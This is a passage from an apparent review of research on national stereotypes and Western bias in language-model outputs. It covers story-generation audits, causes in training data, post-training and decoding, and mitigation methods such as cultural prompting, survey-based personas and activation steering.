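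Nguyen and colleagues first measured how often the stories included foreigners. Among the neutral stories, 11,830 mentioned a foreign country or nationality, but only 210 of these (1.8%) used it to describe a character. The rest mentioned things like food, languages and holiday destinations. Nguyen and colleagues contrast the 1.8% with the 14.3% of the US population born abroad, but the two figures are not comparable, because the 1.8% leaves out stories that mention no foreign country or nationality. The 210 stories are less than 0.1% of all 250,000 neutral stories. Even that low share does not prove that the models left immigrants out, because the prompts called the main character American and a very short story need not say where an American was born.

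In stories with a stronger and a weaker character, a foreign nationality described the weaker character in 8,919 cases and the stronger one in 145, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. Much of this imbalance comes from the prompts, which made the stronger character American and left only the weaker one's nationality open. The 145 exceptions were mostly people with foreign roots. Italy accounted for 42% of the exceptions, nearly all in stories about someone teaching a friend or partner to cook Italian food.

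The prompts cannot explain why different nationalities got different weak roles. Nguyen and colleagues grouped countries by the roles their people appeared in and calculated each group's entropy, a measure of variety. The last column of the table gives the number of equally common roles that would produce the same entropy, up to a maximum of 150.

| Countries | Most common role | Share of appearances | Variety of roles |
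|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee whom an American software developer mentors | 59.3% | 7 |
| Haiti, Nigeria, Guatemala and five others | Patient of an American doctor | 57.5% | 7 |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Patient of an American nurse | 50.5% | 8 |
| France, Japan, Brazil and 11 others | Friend who learns a skill from an American | 19.5% | 19 |
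| China, Mexico, Venezuela and four others | Struggling student in a foreign-language class | 17.7% | 25 |

This is better evidence of stereotyping than the ratio of 61.5. Characters from France were also common in weak roles (12.4% of the total, second to Mexico's 18.4%), but they were usually friends or romantic partners. Many Indians do work in American software companies, so some of the pattern is based in fact, but the models gave Indians few other roles. The models also cast characters as struggling students where it made no sense. In one story by Claude 2.0, Juan, who has just moved from Mexico, falls behind in Spanish class until his classmate Sara helps him.

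### Whether the models were flattering the user

A model might make Americans the helpers only because the user mentioned Americans. Models are known to write what pleases their users, which is called sycophancy, and a user who asks about an American doctor might enjoy reading about a heroic one. If sycophancy were the cause, a prompt about an Iranian doctor should just as often produce an Iranian who rescues foreigners.

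Nguyen and colleagues tested this by giving the stronger role to a character from each of 195 countries. GPT-4.1 Nano wrote 1,500 stories per country, 292,500 in total. Only 172 of them contained a character of another nationality, always in the weaker role. The United States accounted for 21 of these stories, and no other country accounted for more than six. The American rate was 1.4%, about 27 times the average for the other countries. Immigration does not explain the difference, because most residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were born abroad, yet neither country produced more than six such stories.

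The pattern of helpful Americans and needy foreigners appears mostly in stories about the United States, so it is not simply flattery of whichever nationality the user names. The size of the effect is uncertain because it is based on 21 stories by one small model.

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that changing the model made little difference, because the older models had a similar rate of 1.8%. But that figure includes the neutral stories, which the second experiment left out. Without them, the older rate is about 3.6%, so the new model, or the change from "American" to "from the United States", may have reduced the problem. The comparison between countries within the second experiment still holds.

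### Associations in ten languages

Le Jeune and colleagues tested 23 much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt gave one fact about the main character, such as having a low income or coming from Southeast Asia, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. Native speakers translated the prompts into ten languages. The models wrote about 650,000 stories, and three other models then recorded the character's religion, education, occupation and other attributes.

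The researchers looked for attributes that occurred together unusually often, using a ratio called lift:

Lift = share of characters with attribute B when the prompt specifies A ÷ share with B overall

Lift is a group's share of characters with a given trait divided by its share of all characters. If 10% of all characters are Latin American but 23% of poor characters are, the lift is 2.3. The main analysis kept statistically significant pairs of groups and traits with a lift of at least 2. The researchers then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that these raters considered harmful.

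The experiment recorded characters' origins by world region, not by country. The table lists some of the harmful associations and the number of languages in which each was significant, using figures that Le Jeune and colleagues published online.

| The prompt specifies | The character is more often | Languages | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Latin American | 10 | 2.3 |
| Job in science or technology | South Asian | 9 | 7.6 |
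| Job in health care | Sub-Saharan African | 6 | 5.0 |
| Low income | Sub-Saharan African | 4 | 2.7 |
| Low income | North African | 4 | 2.4 |
| Low income | Middle Eastern | 1 | 2.9 |

When a prompt asked for a poor person, models chose a Latin American more often than usual, but the list of harmful associations does not include the reverse, that Latin American characters are unusually poor. Latin American characters more often had only a basic education in all ten languages. North American characters did too in nine of them, perhaps because "basic" included people who had finished high school.

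About half of a model's harmful associations occurred in only one or two languages. English stories often portrayed Latin American immigrants as poorly educated, while French, Italian and Dutch stories had many harmful associations in common, including some about immigration. Stories generally portrayed minorities more negatively in the language of the country where they live than in other languages, and majorities more positively. An audit in English alone would therefore miss many stereotypes. The British raters may also have missed some, since they could not be expected to know what is insulting in Hindi or Ukrainian.

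Six of the seven researchers work for Giskard, which LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) describes as a specialist in AI security. The company has a business interest in showing that current models are unsafe without further testing. It has published its data and code, so others can check the results, but the finding that every model produces harmful stereotypes depends on a broad definition of a harmful stereotype. For example, one association common to all 23 models is that characters in poor health often have a disability. The associations with world regions are more informative than the total.

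### Resilient characters who are always in hardship

Stereotypes are harder to notice when the traits are admirable. In *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole*, Clervilsson and Guo (2026) had a Mistral model write stories in Haitian Creole about Haitian and French characters, using 150 first names from each country. The model then picked five adjectives for each story's character, and the researchers identified the adjectives most typical of each group.

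The Haitian characters were typically hardworking, resilient, generous, modest and persevering. The French ones were melancholic, sensitive and nostalgic, but also independent and methodical. Counting only positive and negative words might well make the model appear to favour Haitians.

In stories written by models, characters of different nationalities can live in very different circumstances. In one story, Wilson, a Haitian, washes with water from a container, puts on a worn-out shirt and broken shoes, and leaves home with some coarse salt and a glass of water in a plastic bag. In another, Hugo, a Frenchman, wakes up with a slight headache after watching a film on his sofa, then drinks a black coffee. Wilson's virtues are those of someone coping with poverty, and calling him resilient implies that he has a lot to endure.

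Many Haitians are poor, so Wilson's story is realistic by itself, but the model seldom gave Haitian characters any other role. French characters could be bored, curious or well organised, while Haitian characters mostly earned admiration by overcoming adversity. Blum argued that even flattering stereotypes can hide the variety within a group. Praising Haitians' resilience may also suggest that they need little help because they cope so well.

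The difference was weaker when the prompts mentioned food or musicians instead of a name. Prompts that mentioned Haitian dishes produced characters who were resourceful but also greedy, weak or desperate, while those that mentioned French dishes produced delicate gourmets. A single model both wrote the stories and chose the adjectives, so its associations may have affected the results twice. The French characters were also foreigners in stories written for Creole readers, which may have made them seem more exotic.

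### Local detail or stereotype

A writer could fairly object to judging single stories for stereotypes, because fiction needs recognisable settings and a story about Ghana should not read like one about Norway. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates good local storytelling with an American who returns extra change at a bagel shop and a driver in Mumbai who turns back to return a passenger's bag. Both stories are plausible, but if Americans were customers and Indians were drivers in a hundred such pairs, the difference would be a stereotype.

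Researchers can separate the two by changing only the nationality in a prompt, setting aside names, places, food and other local details, and comparing what the characters do and what happens to them. Bhatt and colleagues automated part of this comparison. They had five models write children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities, then removed the words most strongly associated with each nationality. Software could at first identify the nationality in GPT-4o mini's stories almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance after the researchers removed the top 11% of these words. For the other four models, they had to remove between 9% and 17%.

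The remaining text was also more similar across nationalities than the original stories were. Bhatt and colleagues infer that the models often insert local words into a shared template. But two stories on the same topic still shared only about 1% to 4% of their four-word sequences, so the measure detects stock phrases better than shared plots.

This method can remove stereotypes along with local details. If "poor" appears mainly in stories for one country, the software deletes it just as it would a city's name. The deleted words therefore need checking too. Bhatt and colleagues compared them with a list of known stereotypes and found that the matches were offensive on average for 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia. But matches were rare, and the ten highest scores were all multiples of one third, which is what a single word scored by three raters would produce, so some of these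 national averages may depend on one word.

A plot that looks like a national stereotype may also appear in a model's stories about other countries. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. In one Ghanaian story, young villagers absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old traditions, so the main character organises a festival and teaches them traditional dances. Most of the American stories had nearly the same plot, set in a small town, so the plot alone is not evidence that the model stereotypes Africans as traditional. The model flattened the differences between countries and added local details, such as fjords for Norway and olive trees for Palestine. The request for a "Ghanaian story" may also have encouraged a focus on heritage. However, the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven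 LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports some evidence of unequal treatment, from research in which stories about non-Western children put disproportionate emphasis on cultural heritage and family.

The same comparison helps sort the findings of Nguyen and colleagues. In their second experiment, "mango tree" was typical of stories about developing countries, while "final exam" was typical of stories about richer ones. A mango tree is a reasonable local detail in many countries. The link between exams and richer countries is more suspicious, because the prompts about students were the same for every country and students in developing countries take exams too. Unlike the mango tree, the role of helpless patient is not a local detail.

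Differences in characters' roles or circumstances could still reflect real differences between countries. Stories by local writers would be a useful benchmark, since they would show how often Haitian authors, for example, write about comfortable or idle Haitians. Clervilsson and Guo had no such benchmark, so their experiment shows that the model portrayed Haitians and French people differently, but not how much its Haitian characters differ from those in Haitian fiction.

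## Where the stereotypes come from

Language models could misrepresent a country because of their training text, the language of the prompt, their post-training or the way they select an answer. Much of the evidence for these causes consists of correlations that researchers found by comparing existing texts or finished models. Interventions, in which researchers change one thing and check whether the output changes, provide stronger evidence, but several concern subjects other than national values.

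### Western topics in Arabic text

Naous and colleagues examined whether the Western bias they found with CAMeL could come from the Arabic text that models learn from. They trained a 4-gram model on each of six collections that developers commonly use for pre-training: two of local news, and one each of international news, web pages, Wikipedia articles and tweets. A 4-gram model is a very simple language model that predicts a word by counting which words follow the three before it. If "a cup of" appears 1,000 times in a collection and "coffee" comes next in 300 cases, the model gives "coffee" a probability of 30%. The model's probabilities therefore directly reflect the text in the collection.

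The researchers then calculated each model's Cultural Bias Score on the prompts with an Arab context. Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western-centred collection, followed by international news and web pages. Local news and tweets had the lowest scores. Many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western topics, and the researchers suggest that much of the Arabic web is machine-translated from languages such as English.

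This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not train otherwise identical chatbots on different collections and compare them. The method may also have affected the ranking. CAMeL's prompts are tweets, so their wording resembles the collection of tweets more than the others. If neither the Arab nor the Western item ever follows the three preceding words in a collection, both may get a probability of zero, and the score doesn't count that pair as Western. This alone could make a small collection look less Western.

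Naous and colleagues also did not measure how often Arab names appear near words for poverty in these collections, so the origin of the stereotypical "poor and modest family" in the models' stories remains unknown.

### Countries that the text rarely mentions

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) traced OLMo-7B's answers back to its training text, which was possible because the model's developers publish that text. They had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, he probably likes to eat" 300 times for each of 110 cultures, and did the same for clothing. They counted a food or garment as memorised for a culture if the training documents linked the two unusually closely.

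Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised items (a correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing). Only 45 of the 110 cultures had any memorised clothing. The model often gave generic answers such as T-shirts, or named an item from a better-documented culture, such as kimonos for Koreans. Both kinds of answer make countries look more alike, so uneven coverage is a plausible cause of flattening. But the evidence is again correlational, and generic answers are not always mistakes, since a T-shirt is a sensible guess about what a neighbour from almost any country is wearing.

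### Text by outsiders

The amount of text about a country may matter less than who wrote it. People writing for their compatriots rarely mention their nationality, so much of the text that names a country may come from outsiders. They describe what differs from home, often in unqualified generalisations. A Japanese columnist might complain about an argumentative colleague without saying that the colleague is Japanese, while a business guide for foreigners states that Japanese employees avoid confrontation. Only the guide explicitly connects the nationality with a value, so a model given a prompt that names Japan may repeat the guide's generalisation.

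Models seem to adopt an outsider's perspective. *Not What, But How* (2026), a framework for auditing models' answers, treats "we" and personal experience as signs of an insider, and "they" and detached observation as signs of an outsider. In *InsideOut* (2025), models wrote interview scripts about countries such as China and Pakistan from an outsider's perspective and reduced people's identities to tradition or a struggle against modernity. "Traditional" and "culture" were among the most typical words for Mexico and Zambia. *InsideOut* attributes this to a lack of culturally diverse training data, but this is a hypothesis. Testing it directly would mean training one model on a country's own writing and another on foreigners' writing about it.

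### Ambiguous words and shared scripts

A lack of text is only part of the problem. Naous and Xu estimated how often each item in their expanded version of CAMeL occurs in a large collection of web text. Models were best at picking out items that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. They often did poorly on very rare items, but also on those that appeared more than a million times, especially in Arabic.

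Many of these very common items, such as "makloube", are ordinary Arabic words with a second meaning. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on Arab place names fell as the share of a country's names with another meaning rose, and dropped to between 40% and 60% for some countries. It did best on countries such as the Comoros, where place names come from Comorian and have no other meaning in Arabic.

Other languages written in Arabic script, such as Persian and Urdu, add to the confusion. The name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane, for instance, looks the same as the Persian word for "weight". Models did worse on Arab places and foods whose names appeared more often in text in these languages. The effect was weaker for people's names, possibly because speakers of those languages use them as names too.

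The way text is split into tokens may make the problem worse. Very common words usually get a single token, while rarer words are broken into pieces. A place name that is also a common word therefore has the same token in both senses, and the model must use context to distinguish them. Models did worst on such names. The problem was most apparent in ARBERT, which was trained only on Arabic text and has a vocabulary of 93,000 tokens, so a large Arabic vocabulary can be a disadvantage.

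The gap between Arab and Western items is smaller in English, but translation is an intervention that changes frequency, ambiguity and tokens together, so it cannot separate their effects. The evidence for each cause is correlational, because Naous and Xu did not retrain a model with a different vocabulary. The evidence also concerns recognising names, not the values or traits that models attribute to people.

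### What post-training changes

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared nine models from two families at different stages of training. They used 245 questions from the collection by Durmus and colleagues that people in seven countries had answered, and measured how much closer each model's answers were to Americans' answers than to those of people elsewhere. Llama 2's answers were 0.3 percentage points closer to Americans' than to Jordanians', and its chat version's were 4.5 points closer. For China, the gap grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, while the chat version was 3.5 points closer to Americans. The gaps for Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

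These shifts are small but similar across the models. Post-training as a whole changed the answers, but the shifts don't show which part of it was responsible, and Ryan and colleagues leave interventions to future work. Three of the four chat models learned from GPT-4's preferences between answers rather than from people's, which weakens the obvious explanation that American raters caused the shifts.

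Even a clear national bias in the feedback may not reach the finished model. Ryan and colleagues used 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, to examine a reward model, a separate program that scores possible answers during post-training. Its ranking of about 20 countries correlated at 0.93 with Americans' opinions of them in a 2017 Gallup poll. Yet the chat model trained with it ranked countries much as its base model did. The researchers suggest that feedback has little effect on subjects that post-training does not cover.

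*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) suggests that one source is the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained the same base models on two data sets and tracked the models' views on topics such as immigration. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, hardly changed that share but raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides.

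Later preference training generally changed the models' views less, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. However, one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. Preference training could also reshape a model's views when the researchers built pairs of answers with clearly different values.

The experiment shows that example answers can set a model's default, although it did not measure national values. The concentration of OLMo's answers on Japan and a few other countries also grew mainly during supervised fine-tuning. Kan and colleagues attribute the differences between Western and Chinese models to both pre-training and human feedback, but comparing finished models cannot separate the effects of the two.

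Supervised fine-tuning may also make simulated people within a country too alike. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models answer six World Values Survey questions as respondents from 12 countries, based on short descriptions of each respondent's background and outlook. The table shows how much the answers varied within countries at successive stages of training, as a percentage of the variation among real people.

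| Stage | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B after pre-training | 121% | 122% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 81% | 43% |
| After preference training | 86% | 49% |
| After final reinforcement learning | 83% | 45% |

Variety fell during supervised fine-tuning, while accuracy on individuals rose by less than one percentage point. Part of this before-and-after change may come from the prompts, because the pre-trained model received plain text and the others received a chat format.

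### How a modest majority becomes near-unanimity

A model that has learned the correct percentages will still give everyone the majority answer if it always picks the most probable option instead of drawing answers at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) controls how strongly the model favours probable answers. For a yes/no question on which yes has a probability of p:

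Share of yes answers = p^(1/T) ÷ (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

| Temperature | Yes has a probability of 55% | Yes has a probability of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 97% |
| 0 (always the most probable answer) | 100% | 100% |

The effect compounds in longer texts. Suppose a story requires five unrelated choices about a character, and the typical option has a probability of 70% each time. Only about 17% of randomly drawn characters would be typical in all five respects, but every character would be if the model always took the most probable option.

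Rewarding accuracy encourages the same behaviour. Ziaei calculated that always giving the most common answer in each country would be right 63% of the time, which is better than any model in the experiment, although it leaves no variation within a country. Ziaei also trained a Qwen model with a reward equal to the share of people who gave the same answer. This reward favours the majority answer. If 70% of people say yes, always saying yes scores 0.70 on average, while saying yes 70% of the time scores 0.58. Training reduced the spread of Qwen's answers from 73% of the human spread to 21%. Since Ziaei changed the reward and observed the result, this is evidence from an intervention.

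Training can exaggerate the probabilities a model gives to answers, so choosing the most probable answer is only part of the explanation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers from pairs of American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied one group's share of the examples from 0% to 100%. On questions covered by the training, the models favoured the larger group by more than its share, even when the researchers used the full probabilities instead of the top answer. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect. The groups were not nations, but training could exaggerate a majority view in examples about a country in the same way.

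When a model's probabilities are already too concentrated, a higher temperature may add little variety. Ziaei fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on World Values Survey answers and found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the spread of its answers only from 50% to 51% of the human spread. Cross-entropy, the standard training objective, is lowest when a model's probabilities match the full distribution of answers, so it cannot explain the loss of variety by itself. Ziaei partly blames it for pushing predictions towards the average, but that is a property of squared error.

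### How models represent countries internally

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) searched models' internal states, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, for the origin of errors. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B on 9,261 everyday situations in 75 countries. For each country, they averaged the model's internal state just before it began to answer, then measured the distances between these averages.

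For the 43 countries with World Values Survey data, these distances correlated with the distances between the survey results at 0.34 (Llama), 0.28 (Gemma) and 0.52 (Qwen). Countries with similar values therefore tend to be close together in the models, but the two sets of distances share only 8% to 27% of their variation. The correlations also don't show that the models represent values as such, because countries with similar values often share a region, language or religion, and texts may mention them together for those reasons.

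In all three models, naming the United States changed the model's internal state less than naming any other country did. The more a country's name changed the state, the more it improved the answers (correlations of 0.49 to 0.65). These results fit the idea that models start from roughly American assumptions, though this evidence is also correlational.

The interventions tested how models respond when a prompt contains a false claim about a country. In one situation, a guest in Indonesia gives the host a present. According to the Cultural Atlas, the online guide behind the benchmark, Indonesians do not open gifts immediately. Between 58% and 75% of the models' free-text answers matched the guide when the prompt named only the country, but only 16% to 43% did when it also stated the opposite custom.

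The researchers then blocked each model's access to the false claim while it answered. In situations the model had answered correctly from the country's name alone, this raised the share of correct answers from 26% to 89% for Llama and from 18% to 86% for Gemma. The models still had the right information, but the claim had overridden it.

A stereotype can come from the prompt even when the model has better information. Only 5% to 8% of answers were correct when the prompt attributed the false claim to a guide to local customs, but 43% to 91% were correct when it also said that the user doubted the claim. A chatbot that looks things up online could easily pick up a stereotype from a travel guide in this way.

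These interventions changed the model's access to a claim but not its representation of the country, so they do not show that the representation causes stereotyping. The benchmark also treats one custom as correct for a whole country, which lets a model score well by overgeneralising.

Research on models' internal states suggests two further explanations for errors about less-documented countries. First, the model may confuse them with better-documented ones. *CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that models identified less-represented cultures later and with more confusion. Second, the model may have the right information but not express it. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) intervened directly on internal features linked to particular cultures and obtained rarer cultural details than prompting alone produced. Both problems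 can occur in the same model, as *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) points out. More training text might help with the first, but the second calls for better ways to draw out what the model has already learned.

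## Reducing the bias by prompting and by training

Researchers have tried to correct models' errors about national values by improving prompts, training models further and directly changing their internal states. Most of these methods bring a model's answers closer to survey results on average, but a method that reduces one of the six errors can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

### Naming the country or using its language

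The easiest remedy is to tell the model to answer as a person from a certain country, which Tao and colleagues call cultural prompting. This is meant to stop the model from giving its default answer. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that cultural prompting brought the later GPT models in Tao's test closer to the survey results for 71% to 81% of countries. For the other countries, it made no difference or made the match worse.

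Cultural prompting relies on what the model already associates with a country's name, so it can replace a Western default with an overgeneralisation, as when an Anthropic model attributed a minority view on premarital sex to most Russians. Depending on the prompt and the measure, it can also produce caricatures or leave the answers for different countries too similar. Other changes to the prompt, such as giving Arab examples in Arabic, replacing a profile with a conversation, or asking for a forecast instead of an opinion, help with narrower problems.

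Prompting in the local language can correct a bias that remains when an English prompt names the country. Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B whether Jordanians would put freedom or security first. In the World Values Survey, 90% of Jordanians chose security, while 70% of Americans chose freedom. When asked in English, the model gave freedom a probability of 100%, even though the prompt named Jordan. When asked in Arabic, it gave security a probability of 79.2%.

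The researchers picked this example for its contrast, and the general results are less impressive. They tested eight models on 27 countries whose main language is Chinese, Arabic, Spanish or English. Prompting in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish usually improved accuracy for the countries that speak that language, but the Llama 3 models got worse for Arabic-speaking countries and the smallest Qwen model got worse for Spanish-speaking ones.

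### Personas built from real survey answers

Researchers can describe the values of people who live in a country to a model instead of relying on its associations with that country. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* starts from the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. For each possible answer, a language model wrote a sentence beginning with "You" that described someone who would give it. The researchers then sampled real respondents from a country and combined the sentences matching each respondent's ten answers into a persona. They gave a second model one persona at a time, asked it a different survey question and recorded the probability of each option. The average of these probabilities over all the personas was the prediction for the country.

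They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, on 35 other questions in ten countries and territories. They measured error as the distance between the predicted and the real national average, divided by the length of the scale. If the real average is 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 10 and the model predicts 7.6, the error is 0.9 ÷ 9, or 10%.

For most combinations of model and country, value personas had lower error than prompts that gave only the country or only demographic details. The improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana and smaller for the United Kingdom, where simpler prompts already did fairly well. This narrowed the gap between well-represented and poorly represented countries.

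Some of the test questions were similar to the ten questions the personas were based on. For example, a persona that states how important God is to someone makes it easy to predict how important religion is to them and how often they attend services. But value personas also beat country prompts on most of the individual questions, so these similarities don't explain the whole improvement.

Adding a nationality to a persona had a large effect when the persona contained only demographic details such as age and education, but only a modest effect when it described the person's values. Descriptions of values seem to provide much of the information that a model would otherwise infer from the country's name, making it less reliant on national stereotypes.

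The simulated answers were still less varied than real ones. Raising the temperature would spread them out, but it would also pull the average towards the middle of the scale. The researchers therefore added a correction that keeps the average fixed:

New probability of option k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × e^(β × r_k)

Here p_k is the original probability of option k, r_k is its number on the scale, and T is the temperature. The researchers solve for the β that leaves the average unchanged. The table shows the effect on invented answers to a four-option question.

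| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 1.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% | 1.0% | 2.81 |
| Temperature of 2 | 6.6% | 27.9% | 58.9% | 6.6% | 2.65 |
| Temperature of 2 with the correction | 3.7% | 21.8% | 64.4% | 10.1% | 2.81 |

The researchers chose the temperature for each question using people's answers to the other questions. The variety in the corrected answers was much closer to that found among real people, so the method reduces overgeneralisation. It can't reduce flattening or wrong ordering of the national averages, because it leaves every average unchanged. It also doesn't identify which individuals hold the less common views.

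### Training on survey answers

Early attempts at cultural training used text produced from surveys and simulated conversations. CultureLLM (2024) took questions from the World Values Survey, generated variations of them and fine-tuned a separate version of a model for each culture. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, this improved performance on tasks such as detecting offensive language. CulturePark (2024) simulated conversations about beliefs, norms and customs. According to a comparison in *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), neither data set was curated by hand. A model that learns from text written by another model may also learn the other model's stereotypes.

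Yong Cao, who led the early ChatGPT experiment, later took a more direct approach with a different team. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models to predict the percentage of people in a country who would choose each answer. Training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human percentages and the model's probabilities:

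Divergence = sum over all options of (human share × log(human share ÷ model's probability))

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so this training doesn't favour the majority answer.

The training data covered 150 questions from the World Values Survey in 46 countries. The researchers tested the models on other countries and other questions. As a control, they replaced the country in the test prompts with a random one. The table shows how similar Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were to the human answers, measured as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

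| Test | Before training | After training | After training, wrong country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries left out of training, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| African countries left out of training, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| Average of all five tests | 0.613 | 0.823 | 0.786 |

More than four-fifths of the average improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country. The model had mostly learned how people in general answer such questions, for example that their answers spread over several options. Naming the right country added 0.037 for this model and between 0.015 and 0.032 for the other six. These gains are small, but in every model the country's name mattered more after training than before.

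Training on full distributions reduces overgeneralisation, and the benefit extended to another survey. On questions from the Pew Research Center, Llama's similarity to people's answers in ten countries rose from 0.617 to 0.767. But with or without training, all the models flattened national differences, varying less from country to country than real people do. Training made the base version of Llama 3 vary slightly more between countries but made the Instruct version vary less, even though its fit to each country improved.

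Training on a few groups can also move the error to other groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared three models' answers to the World Values Survey's question about God with those of 63 groups in China, Slovakia and the United States, defined by country, sex, age and education. Gemma3-12B answered 7 for nearly all of them, including the Chinese groups, although 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1.

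They then fine-tuned Bielik-11B, a Polish model, on the five groups whose answers it had matched worst, all of them American. The training data contained each group's most common answers to 236 questions that weren't about religion. On the question about God, the error for these five groups fell by an average of 16.8%. Error was measured by Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart two answers are on the scale.

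For Chinese groups, however, Bielik's error rose by an average of 50.2%. After training, the five groups with the largest errors were all Chinese people aged 50 or over. The training seems to have raised Bielik's ratings for every group, which brought them closer to the answers of religious Americans and Slovaks but further from those of mostly secular Chinese people. The average error across all groups outside the training data changed little, because the improvement for Slovaks offset much of the increase for Chinese groups.

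The same method failed on Qwen3-4B, whose error rose by 13.9% on the Chinese groups it was meant to help. Qwen is smaller than Bielik and started with larger errors, so the cause is unclear. The experiment used only one test question, so it can't show how common such side effects are. Training on each group's most common answer could also encourage overgeneralisation.

### Learning from local people's judgements

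Surveys give little guidance on how to write a culturally appropriate free-text answer. For *CARE*, Guo and colleagues collected 3,490 questions about culture, mainly Chinese, Arab and Japanese, and had native speakers rate answers from nine models on a scale of 1 to 10. They trained smaller models to prefer the highest-rated answer to each question over the lowest-rated one.

They tested the trained models on 150 new questions per culture. GPT-4o scored each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with scores given by native speakers.

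| Model | Chinese culture | Arab culture | Japanese culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

These gains were usually larger than those from bigger sets of general preference data. But training on preferences between answers adds little knowledge. Mistral, which started with the lowest scores, hardly improved. A version of Llama with extra training on Japanese text scored 5.69 on Japanese culture, compared with 3.11 for preference training alone. Combining the two kinds of training raised the score to 6.01.

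Local judgements can make a model less likely to fall back on its default, but they may encourage overgeneralisation. A score based on one reference answer doesn't reward a model for recognising that people in a country disagree. There were also few raters, and two Arab speakers provided most of the judgements for the whole Arab world. The researchers tried to avoid overgeneralisations they had seen in older data sets, such as the claim that people in China commonly drink soup after the main dish, but they did not test whether the trained models overgeneralised less.

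### Steering a model's internal state

Activation steering changes a model's internal state while it processes a prompt and leaves its parameters alone. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, used it to move three small models along the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. They wrote scenarios that force a choice, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. For each axis, they averaged the difference between the model's internal states when it read the two opposing choices. This gave a direction, v, which they added to the state h in four of the model's layers:

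New state = h + α × v

The number α sets how strongly the model moves, and a negative value moves it the other way. The researchers steered the models towards Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. On average, combining steering with a prompt that described the country's typical survey answers brought the models closer to the countries' real positions than either method alone.

This success was partly to be expected, because the researchers chose α to bring each model as close as possible to the country's known position. The test scenarios were new, but they covered the same ten values as the training scenarios. The experiment therefore shows that steering can move a model to a known position, but it does not show that steering can reveal what people in a country think about an unfamiliar subject.

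Steering also affected values it was not meant to change. When the researchers moved a model along one axis, it moved 72% to 81% as far along the other. Adding the prompt reduced this to 53% for Llama but only to 73% and 74% for the other two models. Some movement along both axes is realistic, since real countries' positions on them correlate at 0.47. But if a country is high on one axis and low on the other, steering a model towards it could correct one value and rank the country wrongly on another.

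General ability also declined. Gemma's accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 60.8% to between 53% and 54% with the combined method, while Qwen and Llama lost at most about three points.

A simpler approach is to steer a model towards a language. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) reports that this improved accuracy on cultural questions by at most 1.5 percentage points and reduced it in some settings. Steering towards a country's average may correct a default answer but still leave overgeneralisation in place, because it does not make the model's answers reflect disagreement among the country's people.

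### When a better average leaves some countries behind

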